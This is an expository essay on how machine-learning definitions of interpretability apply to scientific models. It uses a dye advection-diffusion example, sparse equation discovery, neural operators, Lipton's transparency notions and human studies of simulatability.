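# Definitions of Interpretability in Machine Learning and Whether They Suit Scientific Models

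## Learned models in the physical sciences

In machine learning, interpretability means roughly that people can understand a model or its outputs. Researchers disagree about what that takes. Some call a model interpretable if a person can work through it by hand. Others require that its parts have meanings, that an analysis after training yields an explanation, or that a user can predict what the model will do. When physicists and engineers use the word, they mostly have short equations in mind, and they want to find out how nature works.

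Scientific machine learning uses learned models to predict physical systems or to find equations for them. A learned model is a function or equation whose form or parameters an algorithm has fitted to data, so the term covers much more than neural networks. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define a model as a function $f_\theta(x)$ that turns an input $x$ into a prediction, with parameters $\theta$ that come from earlier measurements. Both Newton's law of gravitation, whose gravitational constant had to be measured, and a network with a million parameters fit this definition. They start from the axiom that the two differ only in size. That may be right, but a model's size, and the form that comes with it, makes a large difference to what a scientist can do with it.

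### A dye in moving water

Someone pours a little dye into a slow, narrow channel of water. The coloured patch drifts downstream, and as it drifts it widens and fades. Write $c(x,t)$ for the concentration of dye at position $x$ along the channel and time $t$. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, derives the equation for such a system from the conservation of mass. In any short stretch of the channel, the amount of dye can change only because dye crosses the ends or because someone adds more. In one dimension this gives

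$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial t} = -\frac{\partial q}{\partial x} + f,$$

where $q$ is the flux, the amount of dye that passes a point per unit of time, and $f$ is the rate at which dye enters from outside. So far this is bookkeeping, and nobody can solve it without stating how the flux depends on the concentration. That is where the physics of this particular system comes in. The current carries dye along at speed $v$, which contributes $vc$ to the flux (advection). Dye also moves from where there is more of it to where there is less, in proportion to the steepness of the change, which contributes $-D\,\partial c/\partial x$ (diffusion, by Fick's law). The constant $D$ is the diffusivity. With both contributions, and with $v$ and $D$ constant, the result is the advection-diffusion equation:

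$$c_t = -v\,c_x + D\,c_{xx} + f.$$

The subscripts stand for derivatives, so $c_t$ is the rate of change in time, $c_x$ is the slope along the channel and $c_{xx}$ is the curvature. Each term corresponds to something visible. At the leading edge of the patch, the concentration falls downstream, so $c_x$ is negative and the first term darkens the water there. At the peak, the curvature is negative, so the second term lowers the concentration there. Once all the dye is in the water, $f$ is zero.

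*DeepMoD* (Both, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) reports real data from a system of this kind, a charged purple dye filmed in a gel under a uniform electric field. The field moves the dye, whereas in the channel the current moves it, but the equation has the same form in two dimensions.

### Four ways to learn a model of it

**Fitting the coefficients.** Suppose the scientist trusts the equation and lacks only the two constants. An algorithm solves the equation for trial values of $v$ and $D$, compares the solution with the measurements, and adjusts the values until the mismatch is as small as possible:

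$$(v^*, D^*) = \arg\min_{v,\,D}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(c(x_i,t_i;\,v,D) - c_i\big)^2.$$

Here $c_i$ is the concentration measured at place $x_i$ and time $t_i$, $N$ is the number of measurements, and $c(x_i,t_i;v,D)$ is the concentration the equation predicts for that place and time. Engineers call this an inverse problem, and it is much older than machine learning. The scientist obtains values for $v$ and $D$, and knew what both quantities meant before collecting any data.

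**Choosing terms from a list.** Now suppose the scientist does not know the equation but is willing to bet that it combines a few familiar terms. This is sparse equation discovery. Its best-known family of methods goes by the name SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), and Rudy, Brunton and colleagues (2016), in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations*, extended the approach to equations with derivatives in space. The scientist writes down a library of candidates, for instance $1, c, c^2, c_x, c\,c_x, c_{xx}$, and computes each one at every data point. The values fill a table $\Theta$ with one column per candidate. The algorithm then looks for a list of coefficients $\xi$, most of them zero, that reproduces the observed rate of change:

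$$\min_{\xi}\ \|c_t - \Theta\,\xi\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\xi_i|.$$

The first part measures the misfit. The second part adds a penalty for every nonzero coefficient, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty. The penalty is needed because checking every combination of terms quickly becomes impractical. Both and colleagues count more than 4,000 possible equations from a library of only twelve terms. Rudy and colleagues use a slightly different algorithm to get a sparse answer, which fits all the terms, deletes those with small coefficients, and fits again.

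The algorithm kept three terms for the film of the gel: drift along the electric field, and spreading in each of the two directions. It estimated the speed at about 0.3 and the diffusivity at about 0.01, and a second patch of dye gave nearly the same values. In a follow-up, *Model discovery in the sparse sampling regime*, Both, Tod and Kusters (2021) gave the algorithm ten candidate terms and only a sample of the film, which had 25 frames of 120 by 150 pixels. The algorithm still found the right equation from a grid of 6 by 8 points at 13 moments.

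Estimating the derivatives is the hard part in practice, because subtracting neighbouring measurements magnifies their noise. The team therefore fitted a neural network to the film and differentiated the network, which a computer can do exactly. When they instead took finite differences on the thinned film, they could not recover the equation. Once scientists have the equation, they can discard the network.

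So the scientist ends up with a short equation, but it is short partly because of human choices, and its coefficients can be wrong even when its terms are right. In the gel experiment, two nonlinear terms, $c\,c_{xx}$ and $c\,c_{yy}$, stayed small but did not vanish, and the team removed them by discarding every scaled coefficient below 0.1, a cut-off they picked for this case. *Mesh-free sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics* (Gao, Kutz and Font, 2025) tested a similar method on simulated data, where the true equation is known. For advection and diffusion in two dimensions, with 500 samples and 10% noise, every run found the right terms, and the recovered diffusivity was 0.49 against a true value of 0.5. For pure diffusion, with 1,000 samples and only 1% noise, 92% of runs found the right term, but the recovered coefficient was 0.59 against a true value of 1.

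**A neural network as the right-hand side.** A scientist who does not trust any list can let a network stand for the whole unknown expression:

$$c_t = \mathcal{N}(c,\, c_x,\, c_{xx};\, \theta).$$

The network $\mathcal{N}$ is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers $y_{k-1}$ from the layer before and computes $y_k = \sigma(W_k\,y_{k-1} + b_k)$, where $W_k$ is a table of weights, $b_k$ is a list of offsets, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the weights and offsets. Even a small network with these three inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units has 1,217 of them. The model is still a differential equation, and the scientist must still solve it to predict anything, but none of the 1,217 numbers is the diffusivity $D$. If training went perfectly and the network returned exactly $-v\,c_x + D\,c_{xx}$,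 a scientist could recover $D$ by changing the input $c_{xx}$ slightly and measuring how much the output changed, but would only think to do this if they already suspected that such a constant existed.

**A neural operator.** The last approach skips the differential equation. A neural operator is a network that maps an input field directly to the response of the system, in this case from the way dye enters the channel to the concentration that results:

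$$c = \mathcal{G}(f;\, \theta).$$

The input $f$ and the output $c$ are both whole functions. In Rowan's description, which covers most designs, if not quite all, each function is a sum of fixed shapes, such as the waves of a Fourier series, and each shape has its own amplitude. The operator is then an ordinary network that turns the input's amplitudes into the output's. Training it takes many pairs of inputs and responses, whereas the other approaches can work from one film of one patch of dye. After training, a prediction takes a single pass through the network, and Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, give this saving in computation as a main attraction. The pairs often come from solving an already known equation by computer, in which case the operator is a fast substitute for known physics. When they come from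 measurements alone, the scientist has a network with thousands of weights or more but no equation.

Rowan sorts the four by what their parameters mean. In coefficient fitting they stand for known mechanisms, and in sparse discovery for possible mechanisms. In the two kinds of network they stand for nothing in particular. (Rowan also argues that the form of a model decides whether it can extrapolate, that is, predict conditions outside the range of its training data.)

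### Symbolic regression

Sparse discovery fails if the true equation contains a term that is not on the list. Symbolic regression loosens that restriction by searching for a short mathematical expression that fits the data, built from variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication or the exponential. The search usually uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of random expressions and scores each for error and length. It keeps the better ones, makes new ones by altering a piece or swapping pieces between two parents, and repeats this over many generations. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid of this search and the library approach that encodes the dye equation as a sort of genome. The genome lists the orders of the derivatives, 1 for $c_x$ and 2 for $c_{xx}$,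 so a mutation from 2 to 3 would replace the diffusion term with a third derivative. The drawback of this flexibility is that the number of possible expressions grows very rapidly with their length.

Symbolic regression can also look for a formula for the concentration itself. For a sudden drop of dye in a very long channel such a formula exists:

$$c(x,t) = \frac{m}{\sqrt{4\pi D t}}\; e^{-(x-vt)^2/(4Dt)},$$

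with $m$ the amount of dye. A lucky search might find it from a table of measurements. But the formula holds only for that one situation. Put a wall across the channel and it fails near the wall, while the differential equation continues to hold in the water on either side. This is one reason why people who want laws tend to search for differential equations, and why the rest of the discussion is mostly about those.

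### Two questions in one word

Suppose the model predicts that a sensor downstream will read 0.4 at noon. Someone who asks why may want to know why the model gave that output or why the dye behaves that way.

When a model uses two fitted constants to describe how a patch drifts and spreads in a current, the difference between understanding the model and understanding the phenomenon hardly matters. Anyone who follows the calculation also follows the physics, because it shows how far the current has carried the patch and how much diffusion has thinned it. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) says that every variable, relation and parameter in such a model represents something in the phenomenon. Scientists are used to models like this, which probably explains why "interpretability" came to cover both kinds of understanding.

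A complete and accurate explanation of how the neural operator works might not explain diffusion. It could trace the computation through the weights, or identify which parts of the input most affected the output, without mentioning diffusion at all. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a network's weights and activation functions have no counterpart in the phenomenon, and that a large weight may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights. They call the study of a model for its own sake "model audit" and the use of a model to learn about the world "scientific inference", and they criticize interpretability research for repeatedly confusing the two. An auditor may reasonably ask what the operator does with a negative concentration, a question of no interest to someone who studies dye. An auditor is suspicious of the model and has some standard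 to check it against, whereas a scientist hopes to learn from the model and so has to trust it. Freiesleben and colleagues hold that this trust has to come from earlier audits.

The gap between understanding a model and understanding the system it describes can arise with a short equation as well as with a neural network. Rudy and colleagues give an example from shallow water. A single solitary wave, which travels without changing shape, satisfies the Korteweg–de Vries equation, $u_t + 6u\,u_x + u_{xxx} = 0$, where $u$ is the height of the wave. The same wave also satisfies $u_t + s\,u_x = 0$, where $s$ is its speed. Sparse regression picks the second equation because it has fewer terms. That model's outputs are easy to understand, since it just shifts the wave along at speed $s$, but it is wrong about the water, where taller waves travel faster. The algorithm finds the right equation only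 when it is given data from waves of two different heights. Lou and colleagues treat this as a general difficulty, because different equations can produce behaviour that is indistinguishable in a finite, noisy set of measurements.

More data would not close the gap entirely. Rowan and Doostan imagine a fit to measurements of a bending beam, $u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$, where $F$ is the force on the end of the beam, $u$ is how far the end moves, and both coefficients are positive. The predicted displacement starts to shrink at large forces because $F$ has passed $\lambda_1/(2\lambda_2)$. In their view, a machine-learning researcher could stop at that explanation, but a scientist would want a further one in terms of what the material is doing.

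Some physicists now distinguish between interpretability and explainability. Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretability" for the structure of a model and "explainability" for its link to knowledge of the subject. Most of the literature does not make this distinction, and many researchers in equation discovery call a result interpretable simply because it is short. The careful definitions of interpretability come largely from machine learning, where researchers usually want to understand a model that classifies images or approves loans. Those definitions were made for questions about the model, and it is unclear whether they also suit scientists whose questions are about the world.

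## What people want interpretability for

Whether a definition of interpretability is any good depends on what someone wants to do with it. The usual way to score a learned model needs only its predictions and the true answers. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reasoned that anyone who asks for an interpretation on top of the score must want something that the score leaves out. In his diagnosis, people demand interpretability when the training objective misses part of what they care about. The objective is typically an average error,

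$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $y_i$ is the true answer for input $x_i$ and $\ell$ measures how far off the prediction is. A company that wants a hiring algorithm to be productive, ethical and legal will have trouble writing the last two into $\ell$. A medical researcher may be looking for causes of cancer, but a model can make the error small with correlations alone.

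Gambhir and colleagues describe how particle physicists try to classify jets (sprays of particles from a collision) as accurately as possible. The classification is usually only a step towards estimating a physical parameter, and much of the extra accuracy does not improve the final estimate.

### Five purposes and an incomplete problem

Lipton found five purposes in the literature, of which trust is probably the vaguest. If trust means confidence that the model will perform well, good test results should be enough, and interpretability adds nothing. It might just mean that people feel more at ease with a model they understand. Or it might mean confidence that the model will serve the real goal. A crime forecast used to decide where to send police can be accurate without accounting for racial bias in its training data or for its own part in over-policing a neighbourhood. Someone about to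 hand over control to a model will also care which cases it gets wrong. If it fails only where people fail too, handing over control makes the results no worse.

Another purpose is finding causes. A simple regression can show a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer. An unobserved factor could always explain such an association, so a researcher who interprets the model can only hope for a hypothesis to test by experiment.

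Transferability is whether a model will still work in new conditions, including those its own use creates. Lipton cites a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The data supported this, because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less of the treatment that kept their risk low. Credit scores have a related weakness, because borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits without becoming any more able to repay.

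Lipton uses "informativeness" to mean that a model should tell people more than its output. He gives the analogy of a PhD student who asks an advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, the student cannot combine that answer with what they already know. A diagnostic model might help a doctor by showing similar past cases, even if the doctor learns nothing about how the model works.

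Finally, people want interpretability to help make decisions fair and ethical. Courts use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release, and the accuracy of those predictions gives little assurance that they do not discriminate by race. New European rules proposed a right to an explanation. Lipton thought such explanations would be useful only if people could check their claims and get a decision changed when a claim was false.

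Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, similarly argue that people need explanations when they have not completely specified the problem. This is broader than Lipton's mismatch, because the gap may be in the inputs, the constraints or the structure of the model as well as in the objective. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness produces an unquantified bias, and one of their examples is the effect of using domain knowledge to select a model. Sparse equation discovery has the same problem. A scientist can put an error bar on the diffusivity of the dye, but it does not cover the possibility that the right term was missing from the list of candidates.

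Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that explanations are unnecessary when mistakes have no serious consequences, or when people have studied and tested a system so well that they trust it anyway. Their examples are postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Their list of five incomplete problems includes the safety of systems too complex to test in full and objectives that stand in for the real goal, as when a clinical system aims to control cholesterol and ignores whether patients will follow the treatment. Scientific understanding is first on the list. They write that nobody has a complete way to state what knowledge is, so the best we can do is ask for explanations and turn those into knowledge.

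### Do scientists want something else?

Rowan and Doostan think that most of these purposes are not the scientist's. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Machine-learning researchers want interpretability for the sake of transparency, safety, ethics, trust and debugging, and these matter mainly when society puts models to use.
2. A scientist wants to discover laws and join them to what science already knows.
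3. So a definition that suits machine-learning researchers may not suit scientists.

Rowan and Doostan support the claim about society by observing that nobody scrutinizes physical equations for safety, ethics or trust, even the equations behind crucial infrastructure. Such questions come up when people apply the science. The claim about scientists rests on an old expectation, which they call "sparse reductionism", that a few short laws underlie a great variety of phenomena. They connect it to the philosopher Philip Kitcher's view that good explanations describe as much of nature as possible with a small set of laws. A scientist cannot easily add a network with a million weights to that set, because it is not in the same mathematical language as the other laws. Rowan and Doostan admit that the expectation is an article of faith, and that complexity science deals with natural systems that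 resist this kind of reduction.

Some of this literature is about science, so the claim about society is too strong as a description of it. Lipton's discussion of causality is about researchers who hope to infer properties of the natural world, and under informativeness he includes cases where the real goal is to explore the data. Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose definition of interpretability Rowan and Doostan quote, list scientific understanding first among their reasons for wanting it. Most of the examples in the literature, however, are about loans, patients and courts.

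Scientists also want interpretability for trust and debugging. The US Department of Energy's *Basic Research Needs Workshop for Scientific Machine Learning* (2019), an early research agenda for the field, made interpretability one of its three foundational themes. It ties users' confidence in a model's predictions to their conviction that the model has the right variables, parameters and physical laws, and it also mentions their need to derive new insights. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) gives physicists three reasons to want interpretability: to check that a model relies on meaningful patterns and not on artifacts in the data, to find errors, and to understand new concepts. Rowan and Doostan have only the last of these in mind.

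Trust can mean something different in science. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) recommends that researchers explain how a scientific model arrives at its predictions, partly so that experts can check its behaviour against what they know. But it distinguishes the trust it seeks, which rests on mathematical rigour, physical consistency and reliable computation, from "trustworthy AI", which deals with social impact and ethics. Its running example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland, in which a neural operator predicts the speed of the ice from its thickness and its friction with the ground. Anyone who uses the model to forecast sea level needs to know whether it will still hold in the conditions of 2100, which is a case of what Lipton calls transferability, though the main issue here is physics.

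Doshi-Velez and Kim's exemption for well-tested systems probably explains why nobody asks such questions about the advection-diffusion equation. Scientists have long tested it and know where it fails, whereas a newly trained neural operator has no such record. Gambhir and colleagues make the related argument that anyone can see from the formula for Newton's law of gravitation that it becomes problematic as the distance between two bodies approaches zero, while the corresponding limits of a less interpretable model would remain unclear.

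Even if scientists and machine-learning researchers did have different aims, they could still share a definition. Suppose someone inspects the pneumonia model and finds that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A hospital manager learns that it would be dangerous to use the model for triage, and a medical researcher gets the hypothesis that aggressive treatment saves lives. Both rely on the same part of the model, and both need that part to have a meaning. So Rowan and Doostan's conclusion holds only in its cautious form, that a definition made for loans and patients *may* fail in physics. The difference in aims does not show that it does. They seem to recognize this, since they argue separately, with physical examples, that the existing definitions are inadequate.

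Lipton thought that linear models had a better record than deep networks for studying the natural world, but he knew of no theoretical reason why this had to be so. He allowed that explanations produced after training might prove just as useful.

### Different scientific tasks

Only some scientists look for laws, and only some of the time. Gambhir and colleagues distinguish four goals in particle physics, astrophysics and cosmology, and ask how much each goal requires of a model's structure, which they call "interpretability", and of its link to physical knowledge, which they call "explainability".

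| Goal | Need to understand the model's structure | Need for a link to physical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | High | High |
| Complex models built from first principles | Can be low | High |
| Fast surrogates for existing models | Low | High |
| Reproducible workflows | High | Some |

To make a discovery with a model, physicists have to understand the model well enough to check its result, and they have to compare that result with existing knowledge before calling it new.

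The second row covers calculations such as a simulation of the universe based on Newtonian gravity. Every step applies a known law, although no one could follow the whole computation. The simulation may produce galaxies with realistic shapes without showing why they have those shapes. To explain such emergent behaviour, physicists often need an additional, simpler theory of the large-scale pattern.

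Users of a surrogate, such as a neural operator trained on solutions of a known equation, can tolerate a black box if it reproduces the original model accurately. Most of the physical explanation comes from the original model, but users still have to find out where the surrogate stops working. For a workflow to be reproducible, other scientists must be able to understand, repeat and debug it, whether or not it is scientifically correct.

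Gambhir and colleagues hold that no scientific goal can do without both properties entirely. This seems right, if only because a scientist should at least know what the model is. But Rowan and Doostan's argument is mostly about the first row. Jakeman and colleagues use glacier models to show how much the task matters. A model meant to explain has to simulate all the processes in the ice, including how its thickness and speed evolve, whereas a model for assessing risk need only cover quantities such as the loss of mass under different emissions scenarios.

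Physicists do not all agree that surrogates can be opaque. *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026), which is about these fast substitutes, calls one interpretable only if its parts and parameters have a meaning in the physical system, because a fit without such meaning replaces one unknown with another that may be more complicated. Opaque models may also offer less benefit than people assume. In the ultracold-gas experiments that *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) discusses, more complex deep-learning methods brought only modest improvements. Where the improvement is larger, scientists have to weigh it against the risk that a black box will behave unexpectedly in a seemingly random situation.

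### What would a scientist do with it?

Some critics doubt that the demand for interpretability is well founded. *Against Interpretability* (2020), for instance, disputes the widespread view that machine learning has an important "black box problem". Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, are more sympathetic, but propose to judge interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible. They call work actionable if it yields insights about an AI model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability research, and they define an action as a human decision that would not have happened otherwise. They grade work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested whether the action helps.

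The second, harder requirement from Orgad and colleagues is that researchers compare their methods with simple alternatives that need no insight into the model. They cite a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. They class some methods for verifying scientific models as concrete but untested proposals.

For a scientist, the decision might be to reject the model, to change it, or to run another experiment. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a physicist before the 1920s whose symbolic regression returns a gravitational potential with an unfamiliar extra term:

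$$V(r) = -\frac{GMm}{r} + \frac{\alpha}{r^3}.$$

Here $M$ and $m$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them, $G$ is the gravitational constant and $\alpha$ is a fitted coefficient. The physicist could blame the algorithm's measure of simplicity, lose some trust in the model, or conclude that Newton's theory is incomplete. Gambhir and colleagues want scientists to settle in advance what would count as a bug and what would count as a discovery, much as experimenters blind their analyses. Otherwise scientists can persuade themselves of whichever interpretation they prefer. Finding that a model relies on the expected inputs shows only that it agrees with expectations, which could be wrong. If no possible finding would change what the scientist does next, Gambhir and colleagues suggest asking whether the analysis was necessary.

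The film of dye in the gel offers an example of such a plan. A term like the small $c\,c_{xx}$ that the team discarded would appear if the diffusivity depended on the concentration. Someone who noticed this could film a second patch with twice as much dye. If the effect is real, it should double relative to ordinary diffusion, which there is no reason to expect if the term is an artifact of noise. A scientist has to be able to read the term and know what it might mean physically to think of this experiment, so the criterion does favour some kinds of interpretability over others.

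This criterion is still incomplete for science. Deriving two known laws from one principle may not change what anyone does for years, yet Rowan and Doostan care most about this sort of understanding. A mistaken explanation of a model can also lead to a good experiment by luck. Orgad and colleagues discuss a similar objection from the computer scientist David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven research by arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that not all work has to be useful immediately.

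Their best example of people learning from a model comes from chess, where researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Physics has fewer such examples so far. Gambhir and colleagues credit machine learning with better measurements at particle colliders and with new insights into the haloes of dark matter around galaxies. But they answer "not yet" to the question of whether explainable AI has explained anything new in particle physics.

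## Transparent models and whether a person can follow them

Lipton uses "transparency" to mean an understanding of how a model works, and he distinguishes three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand how the training procedure behaves and can prove, for instance, that it converges to one solution.

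### One sensor, three models

Suppose someone wants to predict the noon reading of the dye sensor downstream, and fits three models to past records.

The linear model multiplies the readings of 500 upstream sensors by 500 weights and adds the results. The decision tree consists of yes-or-no questions, such as whether sensor 12 was above 0.3 at dawn. Each answer leads to another question, and after twenty questions the tree outputs a number. A full tree of that depth contains more than a million questions. The neural network has only two inputs, the speed of the water and the amount of dye, and three hidden units, which makes 13 weights and offsets.

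Anyone can work out a prediction from the tree in a minute or two, because each prediction uses only twenty of the questions, but nobody can take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the total size of the model and one based on the length of the calculation behind a single prediction. The network is simulatable in both senses. If its nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, a prediction takes nine multiplications, nine additions and three comparisons. The linear model needs about a thousand operations, which would take a person with a calculator an hour or two.

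The network does worst on decomposability. Each hidden unit adds a multiple of a speed to a multiple of a quantity of dye, and the sum has no obvious meaning. By contrast, every question in the tree is a plain sentence, and each weight in the linear model shows how strongly one sensor is associated with the prediction.

Algorithmic transparency also favours the linear model. Its squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, with a single lowest point as long as no sensor's readings are an exact combination of the others'. Everyone who fits the same data gets the same weights. The usual algorithm for trees picks the best question at each step without looking ahead, which is easy to understand but may miss the best tree. As for deep networks, Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem. (He adds that human beings have none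 of the three kinds of transparency.)

Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are inherently interpretable. With enough inputs, rules or levels, any of them can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He admits that "reasonable time" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that people can only disagree about it by a few orders of magnitude. His argument is strongest for simulatability, because even a linear model with 500 inputs is easier to train predictably than a network, and its parts are easier to name.

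Researchers still use Lipton's notions, though often as labels for whole types of model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 methods on 216 datasets. It lists decomposability as the main virtue of linear models, simulatability as that of decision trees and symbolic regression, and algorithmic transparency as that of a few others. Because human judgements of interpretability are subjective, it uses proxies such as the number of nodes in a tree. By Lipton's argument, only a particular tree can be called simulatable, not decision trees as a type, and the twenty-level tree for the sensor would be too large to qualify.

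*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses a more practical test of size, which is whether the model fits on an index card. Nonlinear models can pass this test too. A linear model of criminal reoffending must make risk change steadily with age, whereas a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input, can make it fall and then level off.

### A coefficient that changes sign

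Decomposability can also make a model seem easier to understand than it is. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk with vaccination among its inputs. The coefficient of vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 young people and 1,000 old people, and the vaccine halves everyone's risk of flu, from 10% to 5% among the young and from 40% to 20% among the old. If 900 of the old people but only 100 of the young get the vaccine, then 185 of the 1,000 vaccinated people get flu, compared with 130 of the 1,000 unvaccinated. A linear model with vaccination as its only input gives vaccination a coefficient of +5.5 percentage points. Adding an indicator for old age changes that coefficient to −12.5 points.

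Both coefficients are correct as strengths of association and easy to put into words, but someone who reads the positive one as the effect of the vaccine will draw a dangerously wrong conclusion. Coefficients in equation discovery also depend on which other terms are included. For a solitary wave in shallow water, the coefficient of $u_x$ is the wave's speed if the equation has no other spatial term, but it is zero in the Korteweg–de Vries equation.

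### Experiments with people

Whether people can follow a transparent model is an empirical question, and most of the larger experiments on it date from 2018 to 2021. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and led them through the arithmetic of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose weighted sum becomes a probability) and a tiny neural network. The models had at most five inputs, and the data were artificial, so that nobody could use outside knowledge. Participants worked out a yes-or-no output. Then they had to say what the output would be after a small change to one input, this time without blanks for redoing the sums. These are the results for the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had really tried:

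| Model | Worked out the output | Predicted the output after a change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did no better than guessing, which would score 50% on either task, when they predicted the effect of a change on the neural network. But when they only had to work out an output, the difference between logistic regression and the network was not statistically significant, much as Lipton would expect. The two models were also presented in nearly the same way.

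Slack and colleagues measured simulatability by the length of the computation, counting the operations behind each prediction. In one of their trees, an input that stopped five levels down took 17 operations, and another that went ten levels down took 32. Participants took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than about 100 operations, but they saw no other type of model that took that many, so the failures may have been due to the type of model instead of the number of operations.

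Whether following a model helps anyone use it is a further question. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. In the main design, each person saw a model with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either shown or hidden. For typical apartments, every version made the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

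People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, and people who saw all eight coefficients of the eight-input model were worst. Yet people shown the two-input model's coefficients followed its predictions no more closely than people given the eight-input black box. On average, people would have done better to follow the model.

The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. The disadvantage of the visible model essentially disappeared when they added a message pointing out the unusual layout, and it did not appear in an experiment where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

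This is weaker evidence against transparency in science than it may seem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model gave bathrooms too much weight, which they say would have been harder with a black box. A scientist auditing a model is more like these researchers than like a member of the public who earns a dollar or two for a series of price estimates. Visible coefficients seem to help people who are already looking for errors, but they don't seem to prompt anyone to look.

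More recent studies often use "simulatability" instead to mean how well people can predict a model's output from an explanation of it. Someone can do well on such a test without following any of the model's calculations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) traces this usage and describes a move to replace the human testers with language models, because studies with people are hard to scale. It warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which had people predict an AI's classifications of time series, treats the ability to make such predictions as a minimal requirement, because an explanation that doesn't give people this ability in a controlled setting is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

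Tests closer to Lipton's notion continue in smaller studies. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), people took about 50 seconds to work out what a system would recommend to a group and almost two minutes to answer a what-if question, probably because it required several simulations in a row. In a study in *ReShap* (2026), 50 people see a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man and have to infer its next move. None of these studies tests whether physicists can follow a physical model.

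### A score for formulas

The closest thing to such a test is a survey about formulas. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) generated 1,000 random formulas and asked 334 people about them online. Each respondent got eight multiple-choice questions. Four were about simulatability, for example which option is closest to the output of $\frac{5x_1+1}{\cos(x_2-3.14)}$ at $x_1=8$ and $x_2=6.28$. The other four were about decomposability and asked how a formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval, for instance whether it stays bounded. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer.

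Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted the result, as a percentage, with a linear formula:

$$M = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_{nao} - 4.5\,n_{naoc}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the size of the formula (variables, constants and operations together), and $n_o$ is the number of operations. Of these, $n_{nao}$ are not addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and $n_{naoc}$ is the length of the longest chain of such non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another, as in $\sin(\sqrt{x})$. The penalty is heaviest for these chains and small for the formula's overall size.

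The score is easy to work out for Newton's law of gravitation and for the spreading patch of dye, if a single non-arithmetic operation counts as a chain of length one:

| Formula | $\ell$ | $n_o$ | $n_{nao}$ | $n_{naoc}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $G m_1 m_2/(r\cdot r)$ | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 75.3 |
| $G m_1 m_2/r^2$ | 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67.4 |
| $\frac{m}{\sqrt{4\pi Dt}}\,e^{-(x-vt)^2/(4Dt)}$ | 26 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 52.2 |

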